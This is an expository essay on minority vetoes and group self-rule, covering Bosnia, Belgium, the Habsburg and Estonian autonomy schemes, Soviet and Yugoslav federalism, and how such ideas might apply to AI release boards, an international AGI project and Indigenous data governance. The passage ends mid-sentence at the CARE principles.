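The upper house of Bosnia's state parliament has five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates. Three delegates from one people can declare a proposal destructive of that people's vital national interest. The proposal then needs a majority of the delegates voting from each of the three peoples. If most of another people's delegates dispute the claim, a commission with one member from each people has five days to resolve the dispute, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of BiH. If the commission fails, the case goes to the Constitutional Court. If the court rejects the claim, the proposal returns to the normal voting procedure.

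Bosnia's constitution does not define a vital interest. The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina says in its history of its own work that it first decides whether such an interest exists and then whether the proposal is destructive of it. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, objected that judges should not have to perform such a political task without guidance in the constitution. The judges themselves have held that protecting a vital interest must not endanger the functioning of the state.

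The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina lists twelve veto rulings between 2004 and 2017. The court upheld the veto twice, both times in 2004. In one of these cases, Croat delegates opposed a law that allowed universities to use only one or two of the country's three official languages. A year later, Croat delegates objected to a broadcasting law, but the court found that the law affected a vital interest without being destructive of it. The court rejected all ten claims after 2004, eight because it found the proposal was not destructive and two because the disputed step was not a decision it could review.

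Bosniak delegates brought ten of the twelve cases and Serb delegates brought none. Serb parties have a stronger veto available. A proposal on any subject fails if two-thirds of the members from either of Bosnia's two territories vote against it, and no court reviews their reasons. The twelve rulings are therefore a poor guide to how often Bosnia's parliament is deadlocked. They also leave out disputes that ended before reaching the court and disputes in the territories' own parliaments, which have similar vetoes.

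Even a veto that fails in court can delay a law. On 4 May 2017 a commission gave up on a dispute over an election law, and the court rejected the Bosniak claim nine weeks later, on 6 July. A case in 2013 was more serious, because the law on personal identity numbers had lapsed and parents could not obtain numbers for newborn children. The BiH Dayton Project reports that Bosniak delegates blocked a replacement law on the grounds that the urgent procedure itself threatened their people's vital interest. The long delay in replacing the law led to mass protests in Sarajevo. In September the court ruled that it could not review the choice of an urgent procedure.

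### Belgium's alarm bell

Belgium's Dutch speakers have enough seats in the federal parliament to pass ordinary laws alone. The alarm bell procedure, introduced in 1970, lets French speakers delay a bill. If three-quarters of a language group's members sign a motion, the bill is suspended and sent to the cabinet, where the two groups have equal numbers of ministers. The cabinet has 30 days to give an opinion, and parliament then votes on that opinion or on an amended bill. A group can use the procedure only once against the same bill, so a determined majority can still pass it.

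CPCP (2019), a Belgian civic education organisation, describes the bell as essentially a deterrent. French-speaking members have used it only twice, in 1985 over a university in the province of Limburg and in 2010 over the electoral district of Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde. The district joined bilingual Brussels to 35 municipalities in the Dutch-speaking region, which allowed French speakers there to vote for candidates in Brussels. Dutch-speaking parties wanted to split it.

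French speakers first delayed that bill in other ways, which Behrendt (2012) recounts in *Réflexions rétrospectives sur le sort d'une circonscription bientôt scindée*. Dutch-speaking members pushed it through committee in November 2007 after their French-speaking colleagues walked out. Over the next two years, four regional and community assemblies declared a conflict of interest, each time suspending the bill while the two sides negotiated. Behrendt doubts that one of these assemblies was entitled to do so, but no judge could review the question. The government offered its resignation on 22 April 2010, a week before the French-speaking group invoked the alarm bell procedure. Parliament was dissolved on 7 May, and the parties agreed how to split the district in October 2011.

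On more than thirty subjects, French speakers can refuse consent altogether, whereas the bell only gives them time. Changing the boundaries of the language regions, for instance, requires a majority in each language group of each chamber and two-thirds of all votes cast (Article 4 of the constitution, reproduced on WIPO Lex).

Belgium has a separate alarm bell procedure for ideological and philosophical minorities, which a quarter of the members of a community's parliament can trigger. In December 2025 the federal cabinet approved draft laws to abolish it. The government considers that existing legal guarantees now protect these minorities well enough, according to the SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Abrogation de la procédure de sonnette d’alarme dans les parlements des Communautés* (2025).

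### Why parties use some vetoes often and others rarely

The most important difference is probably what a party risks by using its veto. Northern Ireland shares out most ministries according to seats, so the DUP could table a petition every week and its partners could not expel it from government. Belgian parties form coalitions by agreement, so using the alarm bell procedure forces ministers from both language groups to settle the dispute or risk their posts. This may be why members used it in 2010 only after the coalition had already collapsed.

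A Belgian party also needs allies to use the alarm bell. The French-speaking group in the lower house had 62 members in 2010, so 47 signatures were needed, far more than any one party could supply. The alarm bell can only delay a proposal, while a petition could defeat it. After a long run of defeats in court, Bosniak delegates could expect little more than delay from a vital-interest claim, yet they kept making them. A strict court therefore does not necessarily discourage weak claims.

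A veto can also work without anyone using it. If Dutch-speaking parties drop a bill because they expect the alarm bell, a count of vetoes won't include that bill. Three countries are too few to separate the effects of cost, signatures and judges. They also can't show whether a veto makes a weaker group more willing to cooperate, which an experiment in Ethiopia tested directly.

### Asking an umpire to test vetoes

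Constitutional scholars have proposed giving disputed vetoes to a permanent, independent umpire, which could be a court but would preferably be a commission or a small representative panel of citizens. It would apply the proportionality test that courts already use when a law restricts a right:

- Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
- Will it actually help to achieve that aim?
- Could a less harmful measure achieve the aim equally well?
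- Are the benefits worth the burden on those who lose?

Quebec's law requiring French-only shop signs shows how the steps can lead to different answers. In *Ford v Quebec* (1988), Canada's Supreme Court accepted that protecting French was a serious aim and that rules on signs would help. But it ruled against the law because banning every other language went further than necessary.

In an ordinary rights case, only the government has to justify itself, but the umpire would put the same questions to the side proposing a measure and the side blocking it, since either could be trying to dominate the other. A party that blocked same-sex marriage on purely religious grounds would fail at the first step, because people outside that religion have no reason to accept those grounds. In most disputes both sides would have a legitimate aim, so the umpire would look for a version of the proposal that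 served both. If none existed, it would weigh the losses after hearing from the people affected. Over time, its published reasons would help parties predict which vetoes would succeed.

Critics of proportionality object that it hands political choices to unelected people. The objection is stronger for vetoes, because a veto exists to protect a group from other people's judgement of its interests. Supporters reply that members of the group should say which interests are vital, and that the umpire should weigh what they say. But this gives the group a reason to call everything vital. The review can then limit the veto only if the umpire is willing to overrule the group, which would remove the protection the veto was meant to guarantee.

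Both sides also have to accept the umpire. Bosnia has an internationally appointed High Representative who can impose laws, and the office has long faced questions about whom it answers to. The scholars leave the detailed design of the institution for later work, but a group that expects to lose will care most about who appoints the umpire. Parties can also avoid the umpire if they have another way to block decisions, as Serb members do in Bosnia and the DUP did in 2022.

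### A veto for a board that approves AI releases

A hypothetical nine-member board approves an AI company's releases by simple majority, and language communities choose three of its members. The following rules give these three a veto while allowing for the problems in Northern Ireland, Bosnia and Belgium:

- Two of the three representatives can trigger it by naming the harm and the part of the proposal that would cause it.
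- It covers proposals that would withdraw a language, reduce its safety testing or let its measured quality fall below an agreed minimum.
- The disputed part waits for 14 days while the current version stays in service. It then needs five of the nine votes, including two of the three representatives.
- If it fails, the company can appeal to a panel of three, one chosen by the company, one by the language communities and a chair acceptable to both. The panel has 14 days to apply the proportionality test.

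Now the company proposes to drop Hausa from its next model to save money on testing, and the board supports this by 6 votes to 3. Two representatives trigger the veto. The second vote is also 6 to 3, which is no longer enough, so the company appeals. The panel accepts that saving money is a legitimate aim and that dropping Hausa would save some, then asks whether the company could keep the older model running for Hausa speakers or test the new one less often. If either would achieve most of the saving, the panel should uphold the veto. But if the Hausa version gives dangerous medical advice that the company can't correct at a reasonable cost, withdrawing it may be better for Hausa speakers themselves, and the panel could overrule their representatives.

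The veto protects Hausa because the company already supports it. Speakers of a language the company has never tested have no existing support to defend, and the three representatives can't use the veto to make the company spend money on them. Even Hausa would be vulnerable without the agreed minimum, since the company could neglect it for years without putting a proposal to the board.

The next proposal fixes a fault that lets attackers read users' private conversations. The representatives might try to delay it until the company promises to support another language. The veto doesn't cover the fix, because it harms no language, but attackers could steal a great deal while the panel established this. The rules therefore need an emergency clause that puts a fix into effect immediately if the head of security and one board member from outside the company both certify that it is urgent. The representatives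 can challenge the fix afterwards.

The clause is harder to apply if attackers exploit the fault through prompts in Hausa and the quickest fix is to switch off support for Hausa. The company should be able to do so, since the danger affects everyone, including Hausa speakers. But the certificate should expire after 14 days. The company would then have to restore Hausa or propose its withdrawal through the ordinary process, where the representatives could veto it. The panel should also be able to review the claim of urgency, a power that Bosnia's court said it lacked. Otherwise the company could avoid the veto by calling every withdrawal an emergency.

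### Weighted votes in an international AI project

Some proposals would have governments develop advanced AI together and give them unequal votes. One model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Votes reflected each country's expected use of the system, and the United States began with 60.1 per cent, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without US support.

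Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support, and a united Europe could block a decision. On some of these subjects, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply the votes, so Europe could only delay the decision. No small European country could block a decision alone at either stage. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously. A later agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent.

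Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposal is tentative, and its author expects many details to be wrong. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, the other founding members, would share 15 per cent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone.

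Major decisions, such as what values to build into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second requirement protects small founders because any four of the nine could block a major decision, even though four average founders other than the United States would together hold only about 7.5 per cent of the votes.

The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the headcount requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States would then need another 14.7 per cent, which countries that joined later could provide, since up to 23 per cent of the shares are open to them and to companies. A major decision could therefore pass even if all eight of the other founders opposed it.

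Companies' shares would carry no votes, which could weaken the protection further. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the rules counted only the remaining shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two-thirds alone. To prevent this, a treaty would have to fix the American percentage of votes as well as shares, or keep the headcount.

The proposal also includes technical safeguards against an American takeover. If this proves feasible, the founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. Their leaders would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If each leader could use a switch alone, New Zealand could stop the project for every country, even though it had no hope of outvoting the others.

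Countries outside the project could receive a share of the profits if they stopped training frontier models, but they would have no say in how it was run. Forethought acknowledges that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only feasible one. Minorities within the member countries would also have no votes of their own. A Māori organisation that objected to the AI's values would have to persuade New Zealand's government, which would then need three other founders to help it block those values.

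## Group self-rule in multinational states

Self-rule lets a group make some decisions itself, whereas a veto only lets it block decisions. If a group lives together in one region, the state can give that region its own government. If several groups live in the same area, the state can give powers to each group's members wherever they live, which political scientists call non-territorial autonomy. The table compares five arrangements from central and eastern Europe and the Middle East, of which the first three are non-territorial and the last two territorial.

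| | Who decided membership | What the group decided | Who paid | What a dissenting member could do | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman religious communities | Birth or conversion, within communities the state accepted | Family law, worship, schools, charity | Members, through dues and gifts | Convert, or go to an Islamic court | Tighter state control, then the fall of the empire |
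| Moravia, 1905 | Officials and courts | Its own deputies, and much of its schooling | Local and provincial taxpayers | Ask to change register | Austria's collapse in 1918 |
| Estonia, 1925 | The individual, with growing restrictions | Schools and culture | The state, local councils and a tax on members | Leave the register | Authoritarian rule, German resettlement and Soviet annexation |
| Soviet Union | The state, by parentage from 1938 | Local administration and culture, under party control | Mainly the central budget | Very little | Dissolution in 1991 |
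| Yugoslavia | The individual, in the census | Most domestic policy after 1974 | The republics, with transfers to poorer regions | Declare no nationality, or call himself a Yugoslav | Secession and war from 1991 |

### The Ottoman millets

The Ottoman Empire ruled Muslims, Christians and Jews in what are now Turkey, Greece, Bulgaria, Syria, Egypt and other countries. Muslims made up about two-thirds of the population and held power. Christian and Jewish communities, which later writers called millets, applied their own religious law to marriage, divorce and inheritance among their members. They also ran their own places of worship, schools and charities. The Orthodox and Armenian patriarchs in Istanbul led the two largest Christian communities, and each patriarch needed a charter from the sultan and paid for it.

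Members of these communities were legally inferior to Muslims. They paid a special poll tax, the law restricted the building of churches and synagogues, and Islamic courts did not normally accept their testimony against a Muslim. In 1856, under pressure from Britain and France, the sultan promised equality in education, government posts and justice regardless of creed.

Ueno (2025), in *Burying the Millet System*, argues that the Ottoman Empire had no uniform system of self-rule for its non-Muslims. The traditional account, which Ueno traces to the scholar Alford Carleton in 1937, holds that the empire divided them into three millets (Orthodox, Armenian and Jewish) in the mid-fifteenth century and left each to its religious head until the twentieth. Until the late seventeenth century, the government mainly wanted revenue from the Christian clergy and did not particularly try to strengthen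 them. It then built up the authority of the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchs to get their help against Catholic missionaries who were converting its subjects. From the mid-nineteenth century, it saw the clergy as a possible pretext for foreign intervention and tried to control them. The Jewish community fits the traditional account worst, since the government made no comparable arrangement with Jewish religious officials until the 1830s.

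Other historians had raised similar doubts. Benjamin Braude, whose essay on the system's "foundation myths" appears in *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire*, argued that scholars had projected nineteenth-century conditions onto earlier centuries. The encyclopaedia article *Millet System* says that nineteenth-century reforms formally defined the system and largely created it. Barkey, in *The Ottoman Millet System*, still treats the millets as a successful case of non-territorial autonomy, but one that grew out of ad hoc negotiations with religious leaders. These accounts are compatible on how the communities worked but differ over motive, with Barkey stressing imperial toleration and Ueno stressing the government's political and financial needs.

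A dissatisfied member of a non-Muslim community in the Ottoman Empire could take a dispute to an Islamic court, and many did. Members could also convert, but the government's support for the patriarchs made it harder for an Armenian to become a Catholic without becoming an outcast. The state did not accept Armenian Catholics as a separate community until 1831. Ordinary members had little say in how their leaders used their powers. An 1863 constitution gave the Armenian community an assembly of 140, but laymen from Istanbul held most of the seats even though most Armenians lived in the provinces.

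Foreign protection made the communities' position more dangerous. France claimed an interest in the empire's Catholics, and Britain protected the few Protestants and at times the Jews, often as a first step towards taking territory. Armenian leaders in Istanbul resisted the government's attempts to limit their community's rights and sometimes sought to expand those rights. But control of churches and schools did not protect Armenians from the state. During the First World War the Ottoman government deported its Armenian subjects and killed hundreds of thousands of them, perhaps more than a million.

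### Article 19 and the Austrian courts

The Habsburg monarchy split into Austrian and Hungarian halves in 1867. Hungary recognised a single political nation, although Hungarian speakers were less than half its population. Austria recognised nine languages, and no group had a majority there either. In 1910, about 36 per cent of Austrians gave German as their everyday language, and 23 per cent gave Czech or Slovak.

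Article 19 of Austria's Basic Law of 1867 contained three guarantees. All peoples were equal, and each had an "inviolable right" to maintain its nationality and language. All languages customary in a province were equal in its schools, offices and public life. Where several peoples shared a province, each could be educated in its own language without having to learn another. Kuzmany (2015), in *Habsburg Austria*, points out that the article did not define a people or specify how many speakers made a language customary. The third guarantee also encouraged schools to teach in only one language, and this did little to help neighbours understand one another.

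Lawyers debated whether Article 19 was enforceable or merely a statement of principle. Austria's two highest public-law courts, the Imperial Court and the Administrative Court, treated it as enforceable and applied it in more than 315 verdicts. In one of the most useful, described in King's *Who Is Who?*, the Administrative Court ruled in 1886 that a municipality must provide a school in a nation's language if an average of 40 of that nation's children had lived there over five years. However, the courts could not strike down unconstitutional laws, and Jews could not rely on Article 19 because Austria classed them as a religious group and did not recognise Yiddish or Hebrew.

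If a right belongs to peoples, somebody has to decide who belongs to which people. In 1881 the Administrative Court called nationality "essentially a matter of consciousness and feeling", and said that officials in doubt should ask the person and accept the answer. Twenty years later it refused to let officials infer a man's nationality from his census return, his clubs or his children's school. He might have chosen any of these to please an employer or to get ahead.

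### The Moravian Compromise

Moravia, now the eastern part of the Czech Republic, was an Austrian province of about 2.6 million people, of whom 71 per cent spoke Czech and 28 per cent German. Germans had long controlled its parliament, the Diet, because the electoral system favoured the wealthy. By 1902 they held only 49 of its 100 seats, against 45 for the Czechs, and needed the votes of six aristocrats. They expected to lose control soon, so they agreed to give up their majority in exchange for guaranteed seats and protection against later changes.

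The laws of November 1905 created a Diet of 151 members:

| Members | Seats |
|---|---|
| Elected by voters on the Czech register | 73 |
| Elected by voters on the German register | 40 |
| Elected by chambers of commerce (in practice German or German-Jewish) | 6 |
| Elected by great landowners, without division by nationality | 30 |
| Bishops (in practice leaning towards the Czechs) | 2 |

An ordinary law needed 76 votes if everybody attended. The Czechs and the two bishops had 75, one short of a majority. The Germans and the chambers of commerce had 46 and needed all 30 landowners to reach 76. Neither people could pass laws alone, and the landowners held the balance of power. But the landowners' seats came largely at the expense of the Czechs, who had 71 per cent of the population and only 48 per cent of the seats in the Diet.

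To change the electoral system, the division of the schools or the language of the administration, four-fifths of the members had to attend and two-thirds of those present had to agree. In a full Diet, all 46 German and chamber-of-commerce members could vote against a change and still lose by 105 to 46. If they stayed away, however, only 105 members would be present, 16 fewer than the rule required. Their protection therefore lay in the attendance rule. (King gives a different threshold, just over 61 per cent, but also says that the Germans gained something close to a veto.)

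Czech and German voters were registered separately, so candidates competed only for votes from their own group. Two sets of constituencies covered the same land, so a German in a mostly Czech village still voted for a German deputy. The province also hired Czechs and Germans in proportion to their numbers. Anyone could use either language with municipal officials, and the provincial government translated free of charge for municipalities where the minority was below 20 per cent.

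The Compromise gave the two peoples less self-rule than contemporaries claimed. Czech and German deputies sat in the same Diet and passed the same laws for everyone, and neither group could tax its own members. Each had its own school boards, which chose teachers and materials, but the municipalities paid for elementary schools and often avoided opening one for the minority. The municipal council also appointed representatives to both local boards. In Třebíč, a Czech-dominated council named four men to the local German board, but the German district board refused to accept them as Germans. The council argued that the men's own declarations should settle whether they were German, but the Administrative Court ruled against it in 1910.

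### Who was a Czech and who was a German

The municipality first placed each voter on a register, and a voter who disagreed could ask to move. Other voters could also challenge his placement, and the authorities then had to examine "all conditions". In Brno, the provincial capital, a group of apparently Czech men enrolled as Germans and used their place on the German register to challenge 3,000 of its 18,000 voters. They wanted to move these voters to the Czech register, which had fewer than 6,000. The governor's office wrote to each challenged voter to ask his nationality. It rejected every challenge against a man who said he was German, and the challenges against 1,500 men who never replied.

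In 1907 the Imperial Court ruled that the governor's office had been too passive, and that officials must look for objective signs of nationality before relying on a declaration. The judges disliked this result, but nine of the eleven thought the law required it. One privately called free choice the "most holy right of the individual", and the judges could not agree on any sign that would settle a case. Edmund Bernatzik, a member of the court who had not taken part in the ruling, warned in 1910 that officials would end up investigating people's pub conversations and the books they read.

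The Czech side's lawyer defended these inquiries in court, arguing that if declarations were final, Czechs could enrol as Germans in large enough numbers to decide who won the German seats. Free choice of register would then have destroyed the protection the register was meant to provide.

Schools caused a similar conflict between parents and their nation. The Compromise required elementary schools, as a rule, to admit only children who already knew the language of instruction. Czech politicians wanted this rule because many Czech-speaking parents sent their children to German schools, which improved the children's prospects. The politicians said factory owners pressed parents to do this, and some spoke of the nation's right to its children. In 1907 an education minister allowed so many exceptions that almost any child could get in, but the Administrative Court overturned his decree in 1910.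 The court upheld a Czech school board that had reclaimed 16 children from a German school in Uherské Hradiště, although their fathers said they were German.

In Bukovina, a province now divided between Ukraine and Romania, a man could move his own name from one national register to another, and nobody could contest it. The provincial Diet voted unanimously in 1909 to give Jews their own register, but the central government, supported by assimilated Jews elsewhere in Austria, forced them to share one with Germans. The districts were meant to give Jews nine seats and Germans eight, but in 1911 Jews won ten and Germans seven. Deputies often formed alliances across national lines, so nationality mattered less in the Diet than the seat plan implied. No national group there had a majority, so none was sure to lose every vote.

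Czech and German politicians were negotiating over separate budgets for the two peoples in Moravia when war broke out in 1914. That year the Bohemian town of Budějovice agreed to let each nation tax its own members, but the agreement never took effect. Austria's collapse in 1918 ended the Moravian system, and the states that replaced the monarchy officially rejected that approach.

### Renner and Bauer's proposal

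Karl Renner, a Social Democratic politician from a German-speaking family in Moravia, had proposed a much more ambitious plan in 1899 and 1902. His colleague Otto Bauer developed the idea in a 1907 book. Both wanted to keep the Habsburg state together and to stop national quarrels from dividing its workers. They thought a territorial solution would fail because any border drawn through Bohemia or Moravia would leave new minorities on both sides.

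Renner compared nationality with religion. Catholics and Protestants could live in the same street and belong to different churches, and neither needed to control the town to worship freely. He argued that nations could do the same if the law treated them as associations of persons:

- Each adult would declare a nationality and join a national register.
- The people on a register would elect a council, wherever in Austria they lived.
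- The council would run the nation's schools and cultural institutions and tax its members to pay for them.
- Common institutions would keep defence, the economy and other matters that affected everyone.

Renner and Bauer's plan organized nations partly by territory as well as by personal membership. Districts with one nationality could combine national and general administration, and separate national bodies would mainly be needed in mixed districts. Renner and Bauer also looked back to early modern law, under which the court that heard a person's case could depend on their religion or rank rather than on where they lived.

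Austrian legal scholars generally supported national autonomy but worried that the state would assign people a nationality against their will, as later happened in Moravia. Voluntary enrolment largely meets this objection, though it does not stop outsiders from joining. Funding is also a problem, because a council that taxes only its own members will be poor if they are poor. A disadvantaged people therefore still depends on the common budget, which other nations help to control.

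### Estonia's law of 1925

In the 1920s, Estonia was an independent republic of about 1.1 million people, of whom 88 per cent were Estonian, 8 per cent Russian, 1.7 per cent German, 0.7 per cent Swedish and 0.4 per cent Jewish. Its February 1925 law on cultural self-government came closer to Renner and Bauer's plan than anything in Austria had, and went well beyond the international minority treaties that bound most of the region's new states. Smith's *Estonia* (2016) explains how the law worked.

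Germans, Russians, Swedes and any other national group of more than 3,000 people could apply for self-rule. Once the government approved an application, officials listed all citizens recorded as members of that nationality and published the list for two months. People on it could remove their names, and others could join by choosing the nationality. The register had to contain at least half of the minority's census population, and the council was valid only if at least half of those registered voted. If the register later fell below half of the minority, or the minority fell below 3,000 people, the government could abolish the council.

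The 1922 census had counted 11,989 Germans of voting age, so just under 6,000 had to register, and 11,562 did. In October 1925, 67 per cent of them voted and elected a council of 38, which appointed a five-member executive. The Jewish minority elected a council of 25 the following year, on a turnout of 71 per cent.

The councils could manage schools and cultural institutions, appoint teachers, draw up curricula and issue rules that bound everyone on the register. They could also tax those people if the interior and education ministries approved the rate. The German council taxed employed members according to income. State and local authorities still had to fund minority schools, but they argued with the Germans until 1928 over how much. Local councils wanted to base the amount on the number of registered Germans in their area, but the German council persuaded them to base it on the number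 of pupils and classes. By 1928, lower school fees were saving German parents on the register more than the tax cost them.

Only Germans and Jews used Estonia's 1925 cultural autonomy law. Germans had most to gain from it, since they were scattered across the country and were not a majority in any municipality. They also had money and experience of running institutions, because they had dominated the region for 700 years. Russians and Swedes lived closer together, already had state-funded schools in their languages and could use their languages in some local councils. Many Russians were poor, and their leaders were divided. *Estonian Swedish National Minority and the Estonian Cultural Autonomy Law of 1925* adds that the law deprived Swedish activists of a slogan, because "cultural autonomy" had long been their main goal and now meant an arrangement they did not adopt.

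Weiss-Wendt, in *Jewish cultural autonomy in interwar Estonia*, calls the Jewish minority an unintended beneficiary of a concession to Germans whose estates the state had taken. Smith allows that such calculations played a part, but notes that Estonian politicians of several parties already knew Renner and Bauer's ideas and that nothing obliged them to go as far as they did. The Jewish minority, though the smallest, made good use of the law. The share of Jewish pupils attending schools run by the Jewish council rose from 33 per cent in the mid-1920s to 56 per cent by 1935.

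The Jewish council also showed how self-rule can create a new minority inside the group. Its Zionist majority introduced Hebrew as a language of instruction at the secondary school in Tallinn. Some parents who preferred Yiddish set up a private school, which the council refused to support. The council later gained the sole right to decide whether registered parents could move their children to schools outside its network. Several parents then left the register. They were no longer bound by the council's rules, but they also lost their vote in its elections, so the council had fewer opponents among its voters.

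The freedom to choose a nationality did not last in Estonia. *Depriving Small Ethnic Minorities of Legal Existence?* (Tark, 2026) examines 1920s court cases about people's right to be recorded as German in their identity documents. By the end of the decade, the state had banned people of Estonian descent from choosing German nationality. A 1934 law required children with even one Estonian parent to attend Estonian-language schools. Politicians feared that families were using German schools for their prestige, much as Czech politicians had in Moravia.

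The councils reduced tension over schools, and several Estonian opponents of the law conceded that it had not created states within the state. The law did not settle disputes over land or church property, and minorities had little influence on national policy beyond their few seats in parliament. After Hitler took power, many Estonians suspected the German council of serving Berlin, although its chairman was known to dislike the Nazis. The authoritarian government that took over in 1934 kept both councils but greatly reduced their power. Most of Estonia's Germans accepted resettlement in Germany at the end of 1939, and the Soviet Union abolished the Jewish council after annexing Estonia in 1940. Estonia revived the model after regaining independence, and its current law again lets a minority's registered members elect a cultural council.

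### Territorial nations in the Soviet Union

Lenin and Stalin rejected Renner and Bauer's plan for cultural autonomy before the Bolsheviks took power. In a 1913 pamphlet, Stalin defined a nation as a community with a common language, territory, economic life and psychological make-up. He argued that cultural autonomy would artificially hold together people whom industry had already scattered, and would divide workers who ought to organise in one party. The Bolsheviks preferred to give nations territory.

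The Soviet Union, founded in 1922, was formally a federation of republics named after their main peoples. From 1956 there were 15, some of which contained autonomous republics and regions for smaller peoples. In the 1920s the government promoted local languages, recruited local people as officials, and created national districts and village councils for people living outside their group's main territory. It reversed much of this in the 1930s. The constitution always gave the union republics a right to secede, but there was no legal procedure for doing so until 1990. The Communist Party controlled appointments in every republic, and Moscow controlled most of the money.

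Nationality was also a personal label, recorded in Soviet internal passports from 1932. From 1938 it followed the parents' nationality, and only children of mixed marriages could choose, at 16. The label did not give people a right to their own council or schools. A Ukrainian who moved to Kazakhstan was still listed as Ukrainian in her passport but might find no Ukrainian school there. By 1989 about 25 million Russians lived outside the Russian republic.

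Having their own territory did not protect peoples from the Soviet central government. In 1941 the government abolished the Volga German republic and deported its Germans to Siberia and Kazakhstan. In 1944 it abolished the Chechen-Ingush republic and deported the Chechens and Ingush. These peoples had no court to appeal to and no army or party of their own.

### Yugoslavia

Communist Yugoslavia had six republics: Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Serbia, Montenegro and Macedonia. The government distinguished "nations", whose homeland lay in Yugoslavia, from "nationalities" such as Albanians and Hungarians, who had a state elsewhere. Albanians outnumbered Montenegrins by about three to one in 1981, but Montenegrins had a republic and Albanians had only Kosovo, an autonomous province of Serbia.

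Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution gave its six republics and Serbia's two provinces control of most domestic policy, and many federal economic decisions needed the agreement of all eight. Republics raised much of their own revenue and paid into a fund for poorer regions, and politicians in the richer republics of Slovenia and Croatia resented these payments. People could state their own nationality in the census, and in 1981 about 1.2 million, 5 per cent of the population, called themselves simply Yugoslavs, but they had no republic or seat in the federal presidency of their own.

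In 1989, Serbia sharply reduced the autonomy of its two provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina, but kept their votes in the eight-member federal presidency. With those two votes, its own, and that of its ally Montenegro, Serbia controlled half of the presidency. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991.

### Did the republics satisfy nations or prepare them to leave?

The American political scientist Valerie Bunce argued in *Subversive Institutions* (1999) that the division of communist federations into republics made their break-up possible. Each republic already had borders, a parliament, officials and a recognised nation, so its leaders could turn it into a state once the ruling party weakened. The pattern across communist Europe fits her argument. The three federations of national republics, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, all broke up. None of the unitary states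 did, although East Germany joined West Germany. Within the Soviet Union, all 15 union republics became independent states, while autonomous republics such as Chechnya and Tatarstan, which had no constitutional right to secede, did not.

The republics probably do not fully explain the Soviet breakup. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been independent until 1940 and would probably have wanted to leave under any constitution. Demand for independence was weaker elsewhere. In March 1991, about three-quarters of voters in the nine republics that took part in a referendum supported a renewed union. The Central Asian republics became independent only after the Soviet government failed to recover from an attempted coup and the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union. Henry Hale, another political scientist, points to the size of Russia. It had about half of the Soviet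 population, and its elected president could challenge the Soviet president.

Refusing self-rule did not hold states together either. Hungary gave most of its minorities no territory after 1867, and it still lost most of its land after the First World War. In the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, the republics' institutions probably had more effect on where the state split than on whether it did, since defeat in war, economic crisis or the loss of a ruling party can break up a state with or without internal borders.

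Territorial self-rule also protected only those members of a group who lived inside its territory. Serbs were about 12 per cent of Croatia's population, and while Yugoslavia existed they belonged to its largest nation. Independence would make them a minority, and Croatia's constitution of December 1990 no longer named them as one of the republic's founding nations. Serb leaders in Croatia declared an autonomous region the same month, and by the summer of 1991 Croatia was at war.

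## Community control over data and AI models

A collection of recordings or a piece of software, unlike a republic or province, can serve a group's members wherever they live. Some communities, most of them Indigenous, now claim authority over parts of the AI supply chain. They want to decide who collects data from them, how others reuse it, who builds a model, what tests it must pass, and whether a data centre may use their land.

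### What a community can control

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, uses the standard of free, prior and informed consent. Under this standard, a community agrees through its own institutions, without pressure, before the work begins and knowing what the work involves. A community that can refuse consent can block the use of its own material.

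Once the data exists, a licence can limit what others do with it. Communities can also use labels, which are weaker than licences because nobody can enforce them in court, so they help only where an institution wants to comply. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes these labels as digital tags that communities attach to material in public collections to show where it came from and how others should use it. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have labelled wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 that the Library of Congress holds.

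A community can also write its own test set, choosing which sentences to test a model on and deciding which mistakes matter. Speakers of a language that gets little of a developer's budget could use one to show publicly how badly the model performs in it, although the developer could ignore the result.

Building a model takes more money and expertise, but even small communities have started collecting the data. In Papua New Guinea, speakers of Hula, who number about 10,000, run a platform where they translate English sentences and record their voices, and elders review the results. *Vavanagi* (2026), named after the platform, presents the collection as a foundation for later translation and speech tools. It also proposes a five-level scale of community involvement, from consultation to community-governed work. A project on Aboriginal English in Australia would probably fall somewhere in the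 middle. According to *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025), Google does not own the recordings, and an Indigenous advisory committee advises on their governance. An advisory committee can still be overruled, however.

Data centres use one community's land and water to serve people who mostly live elsewhere. Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Mbororo activist from Chad and former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, published a study in 2026 that links AI to land-grabbing, overuse of water and land degradation, as Grist reports. Territorial self-rule still matters because, while a community that owns the site can refuse to lease it, one that only shares a river with the site needs a law that requires its consent.

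### The CARE principles and the limits of individual consent

Many scientists follow a standard called FAIR, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A university that recorded a people's elders and put the files online for anyone to download could meet this standard while the people gained nothing and lost control of the recordings. The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance are meant to fill this gap. Participants at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted them in November 2018, according to ELOKA, an Arctic data network. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* explains the four parts:

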